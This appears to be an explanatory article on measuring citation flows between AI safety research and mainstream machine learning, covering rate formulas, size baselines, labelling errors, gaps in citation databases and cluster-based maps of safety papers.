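# Citation Flows Between AI Safety Research and Mainstream Machine Learning

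## The claim that AI safety research is isolated

AI safety research is meant to identify, prevent or reduce unintended and harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is about making a system's goals match what people want (alignment), some is about explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings (interpretability), and much of it involves searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. Mainstream machine learning here means research published at the large general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and at their counterparts in language processing and computer vision, whatever its motive. The two overlap, since an alignment paper at NeurIPS belongs to both, and studies of the subject draw the boundary differently.

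Journalists, social scientists and researchers on both sides have described AI safety as cut off from the rest of machine learning. Citations provide a partial check on this claim. Reference lists publicly record the work that researchers chose to acknowledge, so anyone can measure citation flows by counting the references from safety papers to other machine learning papers and vice versa.

### Where the research appears

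In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. ICML's call for papers for 2026 allowed eight pages of main text and set no limit on references. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and a paper must acknowledge relevant prior work and explain how it differs. Safety is an ordinary subject at ICML, which lists it under "trustworthy machine learning" with robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. ICML (2026) also announced workshops for the same meeting on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and on the safety and security of AI agents. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has no separate heading for safety, but its list of topics is open-ended.

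Machine learning papers usually reach readers earlier, on arXiv, a preprint server that Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. Volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject and has some scholarly value, but nobody peer-reviews it. ICML lets authors post there while their paper is under review, so one paper often exists in two versions. Boboris (2026) reported 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before, and announced a new limit on how often anyone may submit (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

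Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, also publish safety research on their own websites. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) encountered this when comparing safety papers with AI ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They could download ethics papers from the proceedings of two specialist conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 labs and groups and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack useful metadata.

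That omission excludes the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a community website about rationality that has become a meeting place for alignment researchers. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of AI risk discussion on LessWrong, reports that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and readers then vote posts up or down. LessWrong's team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective offshoot. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* explains that its maintainers chose this format because they think immediate publication and rating by readers serve a young field better than journals or conferences would. In about 2021, when they wrote this, only 50 to 100 members could post without review, and working on alignment for a living did not guarantee membership.

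Anyone who wants a full picture of AI safety research has to search forums and social media as well as papers. Shallow Review's *Methodology* lists the sources searched to cover one year of technical work, up to November 2025: arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's posts on AI, several conference pages and a year of Twitter.

### The case for isolation and the case against

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, sets out this complaint at length. According to the article, people worried about catastrophic risk found universities slow and sceptical, so they built their own training programmes, funding and places to publish. Those now allow a small circle of colleagues and friends, many of them in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, to work with little outside criticism. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal,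 told the magazine that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened the feeling to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said safety researchers stay away from academic conferences because even the fastest take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI.

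This evidence all comes from interviews and anecdotes; the article doesn't count papers or citations. Some of the interviews also count against the claim that safety research is isolated. Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says machine learning researchers have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, which suggests that impatience with formal publication isn't unique to safety researchers.

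The magazine also discloses a stake in the matter. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), pays for much AI safety work and had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI. If the funding had any effect, one would expect it to soften the article's criticism, but the magazine is still part of the network the article describes.

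Ahmed and colleagues make a more scholarly version of the argument in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This does not prove isolation, since a close-knit group can still read outside work and be read by outsiders. They also stress that members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

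Some people in the field think a certain distance from mainstream machine learning is healthy. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a post by an alignment researcher who once pushed for engagement with the mainstream, calls that push a significant mistake because premature contact can damage ideas that are still fragile. The post concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in the existing literature. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the fields diverge for another reason, which is that mainstream research rewards good average performance, whereas alignment research has to justify the belief that a rare and disastrous failure will not happen. For that purpose, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. If Navaie is right,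 safety researchers might leave some mainstream work uncited because it answers a different question, and a low citation count would then reflect a difference of task more than ignorance.

By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the review from which the same pair later drew their 383 papers, presents safety research as a natural extension of ordinary engineering practice. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are arguing against equating AI safety with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something close to it, but their conclusion also bears on isolation. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed references outward from 11 influential papers and screened everything by hand. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. Others dealt with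 adversarial attacks, the monitoring of opaque models, or learning agents that take dangerous actions while exploring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare these problems with reliability in aviation and nuclear power.

The search method partly determined that outcome. Searching indexes of peer-reviewed papers for "robust" returns a lot of mainstream machine learning and no forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums, caught preprints only by following references, and ended their search on 1 November 2023. The review does establish that a large body of conventional safety research exists. It doesn't show whether the people in Transformer's article read that research or contribute to it, and both accounts could be accurate about different researchers.

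### Four claims under one name

Part of the trouble is that "isolated" can mean at least four things:

- Safety researchers do not read outside work.
- Outsiders do not read safety researchers' work.
- The two groups do not write papers together.
- They publish in different places.

Any of these can be true without the others. A safety researcher might read NeurIPS papers every week and cite them in forum posts, but have no readers among the people who wrote those papers.

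Citations can help show whether safety researchers read outside work, since papers should cite the mainstream research they draw on. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have written a history of this dispute. An overall count of references could easily fail to show this problem, because a paper may cite fifty mainstream works for its model, data and training procedure but omit the earlier work that introduced its main idea.

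Citations received are the relevant count for judging whether outsiders read safety work. Krueger has argued that some LessWrong content leads established academics to dismiss the people who post there. If so, mainstream papers should rarely cite forum posts, but they might cite safety papers at conferences much more often.

Citations do not show whether two groups write papers together, so evidence of joint authorship has to come from author lists. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and linked authors who had written together. Of those links, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% in a version of the network with the labels shuffled.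 This is decent evidence of a gap between safety and AI ethics. It does not measure a gap between safety and machine learning, because the study has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers and most of its conferences are mainstream ones.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva defined safety fairly narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excluded general work on robustness. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers in all, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and the remaining 63 at three ethics conferences.

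That is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that safety researchers publish elsewhere. The machine learning and language conferences account for 97.5% of all the papers in Silva's collection, so safety papers are distributed almost exactly as papers in general are. The collection also contains no forum posts, company web pages or papers that exist only on arXiv, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of safety research reaches a conference. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk, which are much closer to the field's worries about catastrophe, together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Perhaps few people work on these subjects, or perhaps they publish their results elsewhere. Silva also assigned each paper a single main subject,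 which may hide some of this work under other headings.

Citations provide only indirect evidence about this claim. Work in any outlet can cite work in any other, but scholarly indexes cover conferences far better than forums, so whether a citation study includes a piece of work often depends on where it appeared.

### Why authors cite

Even for the two claims about reading, a citation is weak evidence, because authors cite for many reasons. They may want to credit an idea, name the source of a method or dataset, compare their results with those of an earlier system, or criticize the cited paper. They also cite to sketch the background to a problem, often with several references for one general sentence.

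A raw citation count does not distinguish papers that build on safety research from those that mention it in passing or criticize it. If one team trains a chatbot with a technique from a safety paper, a second lists the paper in its introduction as one of nine on alignment, and a third argues that the paper's experiments prove nothing, each adds one citation. Only the first has clearly built on the work, and the second may have read only the abstract. As an example of criticism, Transformer describes a critique that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with the failures of ape-language research fifty years ago. Critics of that sort have to cite the papers they object to, so their objections also raise the count.

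Publishing rules also affect citation counts. ICML requires authors to acknowledge relevant prior work, and conference reviewers can ask for missing references. Someone writing a forum post has no such obligation, so two authors who have read the same things may produce quite different reference lists. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly for reasons like this. They regard citations as noisy and as "imperfect signals of intellectual reception", and point to a 2019 review of citation research by Tahamtan and Bornmann.

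The absence of a citation is just as hard to interpret. People pick up ideas from talks, colleagues and social media, and may never trace them to a paper. Companies also hold work back, so their engineers could rely on a safety paper without adding to its citation count. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combs through drafts before release, and that the prospect of refusal discourages some projects from the start.

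## How citation flows between two fields are measured

A single citation is hard to interpret, but large numbers of them can show a pattern. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *We are Who We Cite*, which measured how much natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, cites other academic fields and how much they cite it. They argue that totals are useful for comparison because a field's influence has probably grown if its share of NLP's references rises sharply while the other shares stay the same. The procedure has only a few steps, but the choices researchers make in them can reverse the result.

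### Building a citation graph

A citation graph is a network in which each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. To measure citation flows between two fields, researchers choose a collection of papers (the corpus), label each paper with its field, download the reference lists from a database, and count the arrows within and between the fields.

Wahle and colleagues used the 76,745 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP conferences, as their sample of NLP. For other fields, they drew 209 million papers from the Semantic Scholar database. An automatic classifier had given each of these papers one or more of 23 broad field labels, such as linguistics or medicine. The researchers counted 3.1 million references from NLP papers and 1.8 million citations to NLP papers. A paper with two labels counted toward both fields.

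Other studies use a closed corpus, in which only references from one paper in the collection to another count. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares NLP, machine learning and computer vision this way, using 138,049 citations among 32,559 conference papers from 2015 to 2024. The fields of both the citing and cited papers are reliably labelled, since the conference determines the field. However, the method excludes many references. The median citing paper keeps four, whereas the NLP papers that Wahle and colleagues studied have about 41 each. A closed corpus of conference papers would exclude a safety paper's references to preprints, company web pages and forum posts, which may be a large part of its list.

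### Rates in each direction

The outgoing citation rate is the share of a group's references that go to papers outside the group. The incoming citation rate is the share of the citations a group receives that come from papers outside it. For safety research, let I be the number of references from safety papers to safety papers, E_out the number from safety papers to other papers, and E_in the number from other papers to safety papers. Then:

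outgoing rate = E_out / (E_out + I)

incoming rate = E_in / (E_in + I)

To see how these measures behave, suppose a closed corpus contains 1,000 machine learning papers, 80 of them about safety. Each paper cites 30 others in the corpus.

| Invented example | To safety papers | To other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 80 safety papers | 720 | 1,680 | 2,400 |
| From 920 other papers | 828 | 26,772 | 27,600 |
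| All citations received | 1,548 | 28,452 | 30,000 |

Of the 2,400 references in safety papers, 1,680 cite work outside the field, so the outgoing rate is 70%. Safety papers receive 1,548 citations, of which 828 come from outside the field, so the incoming rate is 53%.

Network researchers often use the E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988 for links within and between teams. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter, gives it as the external links minus the internal links, divided by their sum:

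E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The E-I index runs from −1, when every link is internal, to +1, when every link is external. For the references that safety papers make, it is (1,680 − 720) / 2,400, or 0.4. This is twice the outgoing rate minus one, so it adds no information. A reported value should include the direction of the citations, because counting those both into and out of safety gives 0.55.

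Safety research looks open on these numbers, because most of its references are to work outside the field and more than half of its citations come from outside.

### The size baseline

However, the other 920 papers make up 92% of the corpus. Safety authors who chose their references at random from the corpus would send 92% of them outside safety, giving an E-I index of 0.84. The size baseline is the share of citations a group would give or receive if references were spread in proportion to the number of papers in each group. For citations to safety, it is 8%.

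In safety papers, 30% of references are to safety papers, which is 3.75 times the baseline. In other papers, 828 of 27,600 references are to safety papers, which is 3%, or 0.375 times the baseline. By this measure, safety research looks isolated, because safety papers cite it disproportionately and other papers cite it less than half as often as its size would predict. The 828 outside citations make up 53% of all citations to safety papers only because the other group is so large that 3% of its references outnumber the 720 citations between safety papers.

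In *Homophily in Complex Networks*, an overview of ways to measure whether like connects with like, Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn that the E-I index ignores group sizes, so a score of 0 does not mean random mixing. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (2022) describes a real case in which employees were more likely to be in contact with a given teammate than with a given colleague outside the team. The index was still positive, because far more people work outside a team than inside it.

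Both descriptions of the invented field are accurate. A safety author in the example cites 21 outside papers for every nine safety papers, which suggests that safety authors do read mainstream work. The average author outside safety cites 0.9 safety papers, compared with 2.4 if citations were proportional to field size. The rate shows what safety researchers read, while the comparison with the baseline is better for judging whether the wider field gives safety attention in proportion to safety's output. A study that reports only one of these measures could be used to support either description, depending on which measure it chose.

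There is also more than one way to calculate the baseline. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, give this formula for the expected number of citations from field i to field j:

expected citations = (N_i / N) × (N_j / N) × C

Here N_i and N_j are the numbers of papers in the two fields, N is the number of papers overall and C is the number of citations. The observed number of citations is divided by the expected number, and a ratio above 1 means a stronger flow than expected from the fields' sizes. In the invented example, other papers would be expected to cite safety papers 0.92 × 0.08 × 30,000 = 2,208 times. They do so 828 times, so the ratio is again 0.375.

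Li and colleagues describe their baseline as preserving each field's total references and citations, but the formula they print uses numbers of papers. In the example, safety papers receive 1,548 of the 30,000 citations, or 5.2%, so a baseline built on citation totals would predict 1,424 citations to them from other papers. Using that baseline raises the ratio for other papers citing safety from 0.375 to 0.58, and the ratio for safety citing itself from 3.75 to 5.8. Under the paper-count baseline, a field whose papers attract few citations from anyone will seem neglected by outsiders in particular. The citation-total baseline removes that effect, but it also removes any evidence that the field is little read overall.

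Measures of citation flow also need to account for time, because safety research is growing quickly and authors can rarely cite papers that have not yet appeared. In Silva's count of conference papers, safety made up 3.1% of the whole collection but only about 1.8% of the papers from before 2025. Someone writing in 2025 who gave 2% of their references to safety would fall short of the 3.1% baseline but slightly exceed the share available to cite. A careful study would compare each year's references with the papers that existed at the time.

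### The effect of one famous paper

A few papers receive a great many citations and most receive few, a pattern Li and colleagues found in all five subfields of AI they examined. Suppose that in the invented example a single safety paper received 500 of the 828 outside citations, and that no safety paper cites it. Without those 500 citations, the incoming rate falls from 53% to 31%, and the share of other papers' references that go to safety falls from 3% to 1.2%.

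More than half of the 920 other papers would have to cite that one paper, which could happen if it introduced a training method or dataset that everyone uses. Leaving it out would hide a real contribution from safety research to the mainstream, but including it would suggest broad interest in safety when there may only be broad use of one tool. It is therefore sensible to publish the rate both with and without such papers.

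Averages have the same weakness. Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, proposed a measure that resists it: the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. They designed it for journals, and *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals* (2020) extends it to any two sets of papers. For groups A and B the formula is:

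S = Σ [P_A(more than c) + ½ P_A(exactly c)] × P_B(exactly c)

The sum runs over every possible number of citations c, and P_A and P_B are the fractions of papers in each group with c citations. A tie counts as half a win, so two groups with the same distribution score 50%. Suppose group A has papers with 0, 2 and 10 citations and group B has papers with 1, 2 and 3. Group A's average is twice group B's, but A wins four of the nine possible pairings, loses four and ties one, so the index is 50%.

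Milojević and colleagues describe a real and much more extreme case. In 2010, one article about crystallography software received 6,890 citations, while the next most cited article in its journal received 21. The journal's average rose above that of *Nature*, but a random article from it had only a 5% chance of having more citations than a random article from *Nature*. The index is well suited to comparing the attention a typical safety paper gets with the attention a typical machine learning paper gets. It does not account for who is citing, so a group whose members cite only one another could still score highly.

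Betweenness centrality is a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest paths between other papers in the citation graph. For each pair of other papers, one finds the shortest chains of references that connect them and works out what fraction pass through the paper in question. Adding up those fractions over all pairs gives the score:

betweenness of v = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

In this formula, σ_st is the number of shortest paths between papers s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number that pass through v. If a single paper connects two otherwise separate clusters, every path between them passes through it, so its score is high even if it has few citations. References nearly always point back in time, so analysts often ignore the direction of citations when finding paths. A survey that cites a hundred papers in each of two fields can then appear to be an important bridge even if no paper has cited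 it.

A high score also needs a baseline. Roytburg and Miller calculated a related measure for people who write about AI safety and AI ethics, and found that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore arises because well-connected people tend to lie on the shortest paths between others, and only a little of it comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

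### Wrong labels

A person or a program has to decide which papers are about safety. Because safety papers are a small minority, even an accurate program can produce a safety group in which many papers are about something else.

If a classifier finds all 80 safety papers in the invented corpus but wrongly labels 5% of the other 920 as safety, it adds 46 papers that don't belong. The "safety" group then has 126 papers, 37% of them mislabelled. Missing 5% of the real safety papers would lose only four. The imbalance gets worse as the field gets smaller. If safety made up 3% of the corpus, about the share Silva found, most of the papers the same classifier labelled as safety would be mislabelled.

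Mislabeling mainstream papers as safety papers makes safety look more open than it is. If the 46 mislabeled papers cite and are cited like other papers, the outgoing rate rises from 70% to 76% and the incoming rate from 53% to 69%. Citation within the safety group falls from 3.75 to 1.9 times the baseline, because some citations between mainstream papers are now counted as citations between the two fields. This error is therefore unlikely to explain a finding of strong isolation, but it could explain a finding of openness.

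Published classifiers make more mistakes than the one in the example. Wahle and colleagues report 86% accuracy in sorting papers into 23 broad fields. For subfields of computer science, which are closer to what a safety study would need, their classifier scored 74% on a measure that penalizes both wrongly included and wrongly omitted papers.

Roytburg and Miller used a stricter procedure to select papers. They wrote 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics after reading surveys of both fields, and had two graduate researchers review the lists. A language model then judged each paper that matched a keyword, which reduced 102,329 papers to 6,442. They tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled examples, including 75 clear safety papers and 75 clear ethics papers. This test is useful for finding what the keywords miss but less useful for measuring false alarms, because safety papers made up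 a third of the test and only about 3% of the papers that the procedure had to sort.

Checking labels by hand can reduce errors, but it can't settle disagreements about what counts as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted work on robustness as safety research, while Silva left most of it out, so they would label many of the same papers differently even if no one made a mistake.

### Missing references

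No database holds every reference. Muntakim and colleagues looked up 32,559 papers in Semantic Scholar, which returned reference lists for only 21,633 of them (66%), even though all the papers they looked up came from well-known conferences.

OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022, has larger gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that 64% of the database's 271 million standard records had no references at all. Coverage is better for recent publications. They cite a comparison of 16.8 million of these, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references and the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus held 725 million and 727 million. Part of the difference arises because Web of Science and Scopus keep references to sources they do not index as secondary entries, while OpenAlex drops them. Borrego and Urbano also show an article for which OpenAlex recorded five of nine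 references, and one of the missing four was a book that the database does index. They conclude that the data need intensive cleaning, though they also cite work that found OpenAlex suitable for citation analysis in most fields.

Some records list references that are not in the paper. OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref, where publishers register their papers. Borrego and Urbano report that a 2024 investigation by Besançon and colleagues examined three journals from one publisher and found that at least 9% of the references the publisher had registered did not appear in the articles.

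Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023) point out in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)* that many computer science conference papers have no DOI, the permanent identifier that Crossref and similar services use to match citations. They recovered more than 510,000 missing citations by extracting them from the text of about 60,000 such papers. Li and colleagues found papers by DOI, so their study left out any conference paper without one.

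Google Scholar gathers its material automatically from the web. It covers much more than the other databases but has less quality control, and it tends to combine the citations of a paper's different versions. Its counts can therefore be much higher. Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex. Their list of the most cited papers, also drawn from OpenAlex, gives it 21,210. The two OpenAlex totals may differ because the preprint and conference versions have separate records.

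Li and colleagues argue that undercounting hardly affects comparisons between fields as long as all the data come from one source. That is true if the losses are spread evenly. If a database missed a random half of all the references in the invented example, every rate would stay the same. But suppose it misses only half of the references to safety papers, because many of those papers exist only as preprints or web pages. The outgoing rate rises from 70% to 82%, since half of safety papers' references to one another are missing, and the share of other papers' references that go to safety falls from 3% to 1.5%. Safety researchers would seem to rely more on mainstream work, and to be ignored more by the mainstream, than they really are. The incoming rate would stay at 53%, so checking it would not reveal the problem. These databases also lack most forum posts, and that loss would be even more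 uneven.

### What is normal between neighbouring fields

A ratio of 1 means that citations between two fields match the baseline expected from their size. Fields aren't expected to match this baseline exactly, so a ratio for AI safety would mean little without others to compare it with. Muntakim and colleagues give such ratios for branches of AI from 2022 to 2024, and Li and colleagues give them for 2000 to 2024.

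| Citing field → cited field | Muntakim and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NLP → NLP | 1.99 | 4.6 |
| Vision → vision | 2.12 | 5.3 |
| Machine learning → machine learning | 2.26 | not reported |
| Vision → machine learning | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| Machine learning → vision | 0.65 | at most 0.3 |
| Machine learning → NLP | 0.38 | at most 0.3 |
| Vision → NLP | 0.11 | not reported |

Computer vision cites machine learning about as often as size predicts, but machine learning cites computer vision less than size predicts. Li and colleagues found NLP moving towards the same pattern, with its ratio for citing machine learning rising over the years from 0.6 to 1.1. Specialists need general methods more than the people who develop those methods need any one application. The invented ratio of 0.375 for other papers citing safety is almost the same as the actual ratio of 0.38 for machine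 learning citing NLP. A real result of that size would put safety in the same position as an established neighbouring field, and would be poor evidence that mainstream researchers avoid citing safety in particular.

The ratios for fields citing themselves are harder to compare because their maximum depends on the field's size. If all papers make equally many references, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3 for a group with 30% of the papers, but it could reach 12.5 for a group with 8%. The figure of 5.3 for vision also points to a problem in Li and colleagues' data. Vision has 27% of their papers, so under their formula a ratio of 5.3 means that about 39% of all the citations they counted go from vision papers to vision papers. This is possible only if vision papers have many more recorded references than the rest. If the machine learning papers had unusually few recorded references, all the ratios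 for machine learning citing other fields would be too low. Muntakim and colleagues' data is also limited, because NeurIPS is their only machine learning conference.

Fields can also be compared by the raw percentage of their references that stay within the field. Wahle and colleagues found that 5% of the references in NLP papers went to other NLP papers in 1980, 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020, and that in 2022 the share matched the average for their 23 fields. By this measure, the invented safety papers, at 30%, are less inward-looking than a typical academic field. But NLP also grew enormously over those decades, and a larger field has more of its own work to cite. Wahle and colleagues doubt that growth fully explains the increase, because other fields grew too without a similar change. They also found that all 23 fields give more citations than they receive, which suggests that the imbalance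 comes from the way the data record citations and need not mean that a field is neglected.

Older work compared AI as a whole with other disciplines. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database Microsoft has since shut down, to follow AI papers from 1950 onward. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while later ones cited mathematics and computer science most. Other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI in proportion to its growing output. *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* (Frank) adds that companies were replacing universities at the centre of AI's citation network and that social scientists were less likely to cite company research. AI as a whole once had roughly the relation to social science that people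 now attribute to AI safety and machine learning. The study ends before the spread of chatbots, so it is useful as history but does not measure current flows.

*Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux's analysis for the data company Digital Science, mapped citations among 172 fields between 2014 and 2023. AI, machine learning and computational mathematics were closely linked. Computational chemistry was far from AI and machine learning, with less than 10% of its citations going to each. The map leaves out links below 10% and does not adjust for field size, so it would omit links to a field with 8% of the papers even if every field cited it in proportion to its size.

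### Co-authorship, and the study that is missing

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations, partly because citations are noisy. They argue that writing a paper together is the most direct sign that people engage fully with each other's research, and that AI papers have enough authors (20,690 people for 6,442 papers) to make the co-authorship network dense enough to analyse. Citations also have a direction, which they regard as an extra complication when studying how far apart two communities are.

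Citations help measure isolation from machine learning mainly because they have a direction. Co-authorship is mutual, so it can't show that one group reads another without being read in return. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their co-authorship network does not capture this sort of passive influence. In that network, 83.1% of links were within safety or within ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, they classed 1,233 as purely safety and 1,003 as purely ethics, and random pairing between groups of those sizes would keep about half of all links inside a group. These links are co-authorships, not citations, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the study as an investigation of citation patterns that found "citation homophily".

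No study seems to have measured citations in both directions between AI safety as a whole and the rest of machine learning. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early quantitative survey of the field, reports a marked increase in research after 2015 and lists open topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map of safety research links terms that occur together in titles and abstracts, so it shows shared vocabulary rather than who cites whom. Navaie examined references in a pilot study of ten alignment papers, but to learn how alignment researchers check their results, not which fields they read. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim, though with so few papers and only one person coding them, the true share of alignment papers that do could be as high as 28%. Mosbach and colleagues have built a citation graph, but only for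 interpretability.

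## Where safety papers sit in citation maps, and how often they are cited

Citation maps offer a rougher test of isolation that doesn't require anyone to label papers in advance. A map groups papers by their citation links, whatever their subject, and researchers then look at where the papers on a given subject fall. Papers in a separate field should cite one another enough to form their own cluster, while those in a well-integrated field should appear in clusters alongside work on vision, language or robotics.

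### How the map works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built the map behind the main study of this kind. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The team started with about 55 million articles that each had at least one reference and one citation, joined by 1.4 billion links. They used the Leiden algorithm to search for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the density of links inside groups minus the density expected if papers were grouped at random. They then broke up clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moved those articles, along with others left out of the first round, to the cluster they had the most links with. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million articles, or about 830 each.

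Clusters this small weaken the test, because almost any specialism with a few hundred papers will get one. Papers also often cite work outside their own cluster. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked the clusters against 1.6 million review articles, which each survey a single topic, and found that on average only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review.

Links between clusters are therefore better evidence than the existence of a cluster. Rahkovsky and colleagues measured the tie from cluster A to cluster B by a simple fraction:

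strength = links between A and B / all links between A and other clusters

The CSET study of safety research doesn't report values for the safety clusters. These would show which parts of machine learning the clusters are closest to, but not which side cites the other.

### Eight clusters out of two thousand

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for technical safety research on this map. They covered robustness (why systems that usually work can fail in some circumstances), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a model learns what its goal should be instead of having a programmer write it down. Their search had four steps.

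1. They took search terms from three overviews of the field and the papers cited there. The terms run from "adversarial example" and "human feedback" to "superintelligence", "AI alignment" and "corrigibility", which is roughly a system's openness to correction.
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the terms and at least half were AI papers. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 prominent recent papers in each cluster and kept 13. The rejected clusters dealt with such things as spelling correction and electronic health records.
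4. They judged the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped five clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share judged relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

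Toner and Acharya counted nearly 2,000 clusters in which most papers were about AI, containing over 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters contained 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of that total, so the two concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. This figure could be too high or too low, because they estimated that about 2,500 of the papers in the safety clusters were not relevant and expected many relevant papers to be in clusters they had left out.

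AI safety papers are spread across the map. Those on adversarial examples are grouped with other research on adversarial examples, and those on reward learning fall within research on how people and robots interact. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2014, is the most cited paper in the interpretability clusters, with more than twice as many citations as the next. On this evidence, the technical topics people classify as safety look like ordinary machine learning specialisms.

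### What the filters let through

The method was very unlikely to find safety research spread thinly through machine learning, because each threshold removes clusters in which safety is a minority interest. Those are the clusters where one would expect well-integrated work. Toner and Acharya give the example of a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a neural network). Such a paper might sit in a general cluster on that technique, which they would not count.

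Toner and Acharya estimated that about 530 of the 2,775 papers in the five clusters they rejected in the last step were relevant. One of these clusters was mainly about natural language processing and mixed studies of how models represent language with studies of how to make them perform better. They found it hard to separate the two, and put the relevant share at a very tentative 16%. Nobody sampled the clusters that failed earlier steps, so the study doesn't show what fraction of safety research sits in clusters of its own.

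The keywords also affected the result. "Transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab" will match many papers by people with no particular interest in AI risk, while safety papers that use none of the keywords count only if they share a cluster with papers that do. The requirement that half the papers be about AI relies on a program that could not classify every paper. CSET advises analysts to filter for clusters in which the program labeled at least half of the papers.

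Two of the relevance estimates also differ between the main text and the appendix. For cluster #24156, on learning from human feedback and demonstrations, the main text gives 81% and the appendix 56%. For #78510, on people training robots, the figures are 62% and 59%. The stated margin of error is 10 percentage points, which covers the second discrepancy but not the first. Toner and Acharya don't explain the larger gap, but they say they hesitated over whether robots imitating people counted as reward learning, and a change of mind about that could change the estimate substantially. Using the lower figures would reduce the number of relevant papers in the reward learning clusters from about 2,900 to about 2,550. All eight clusters would still clear the 40% threshold, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on two people's reading of abstracts.

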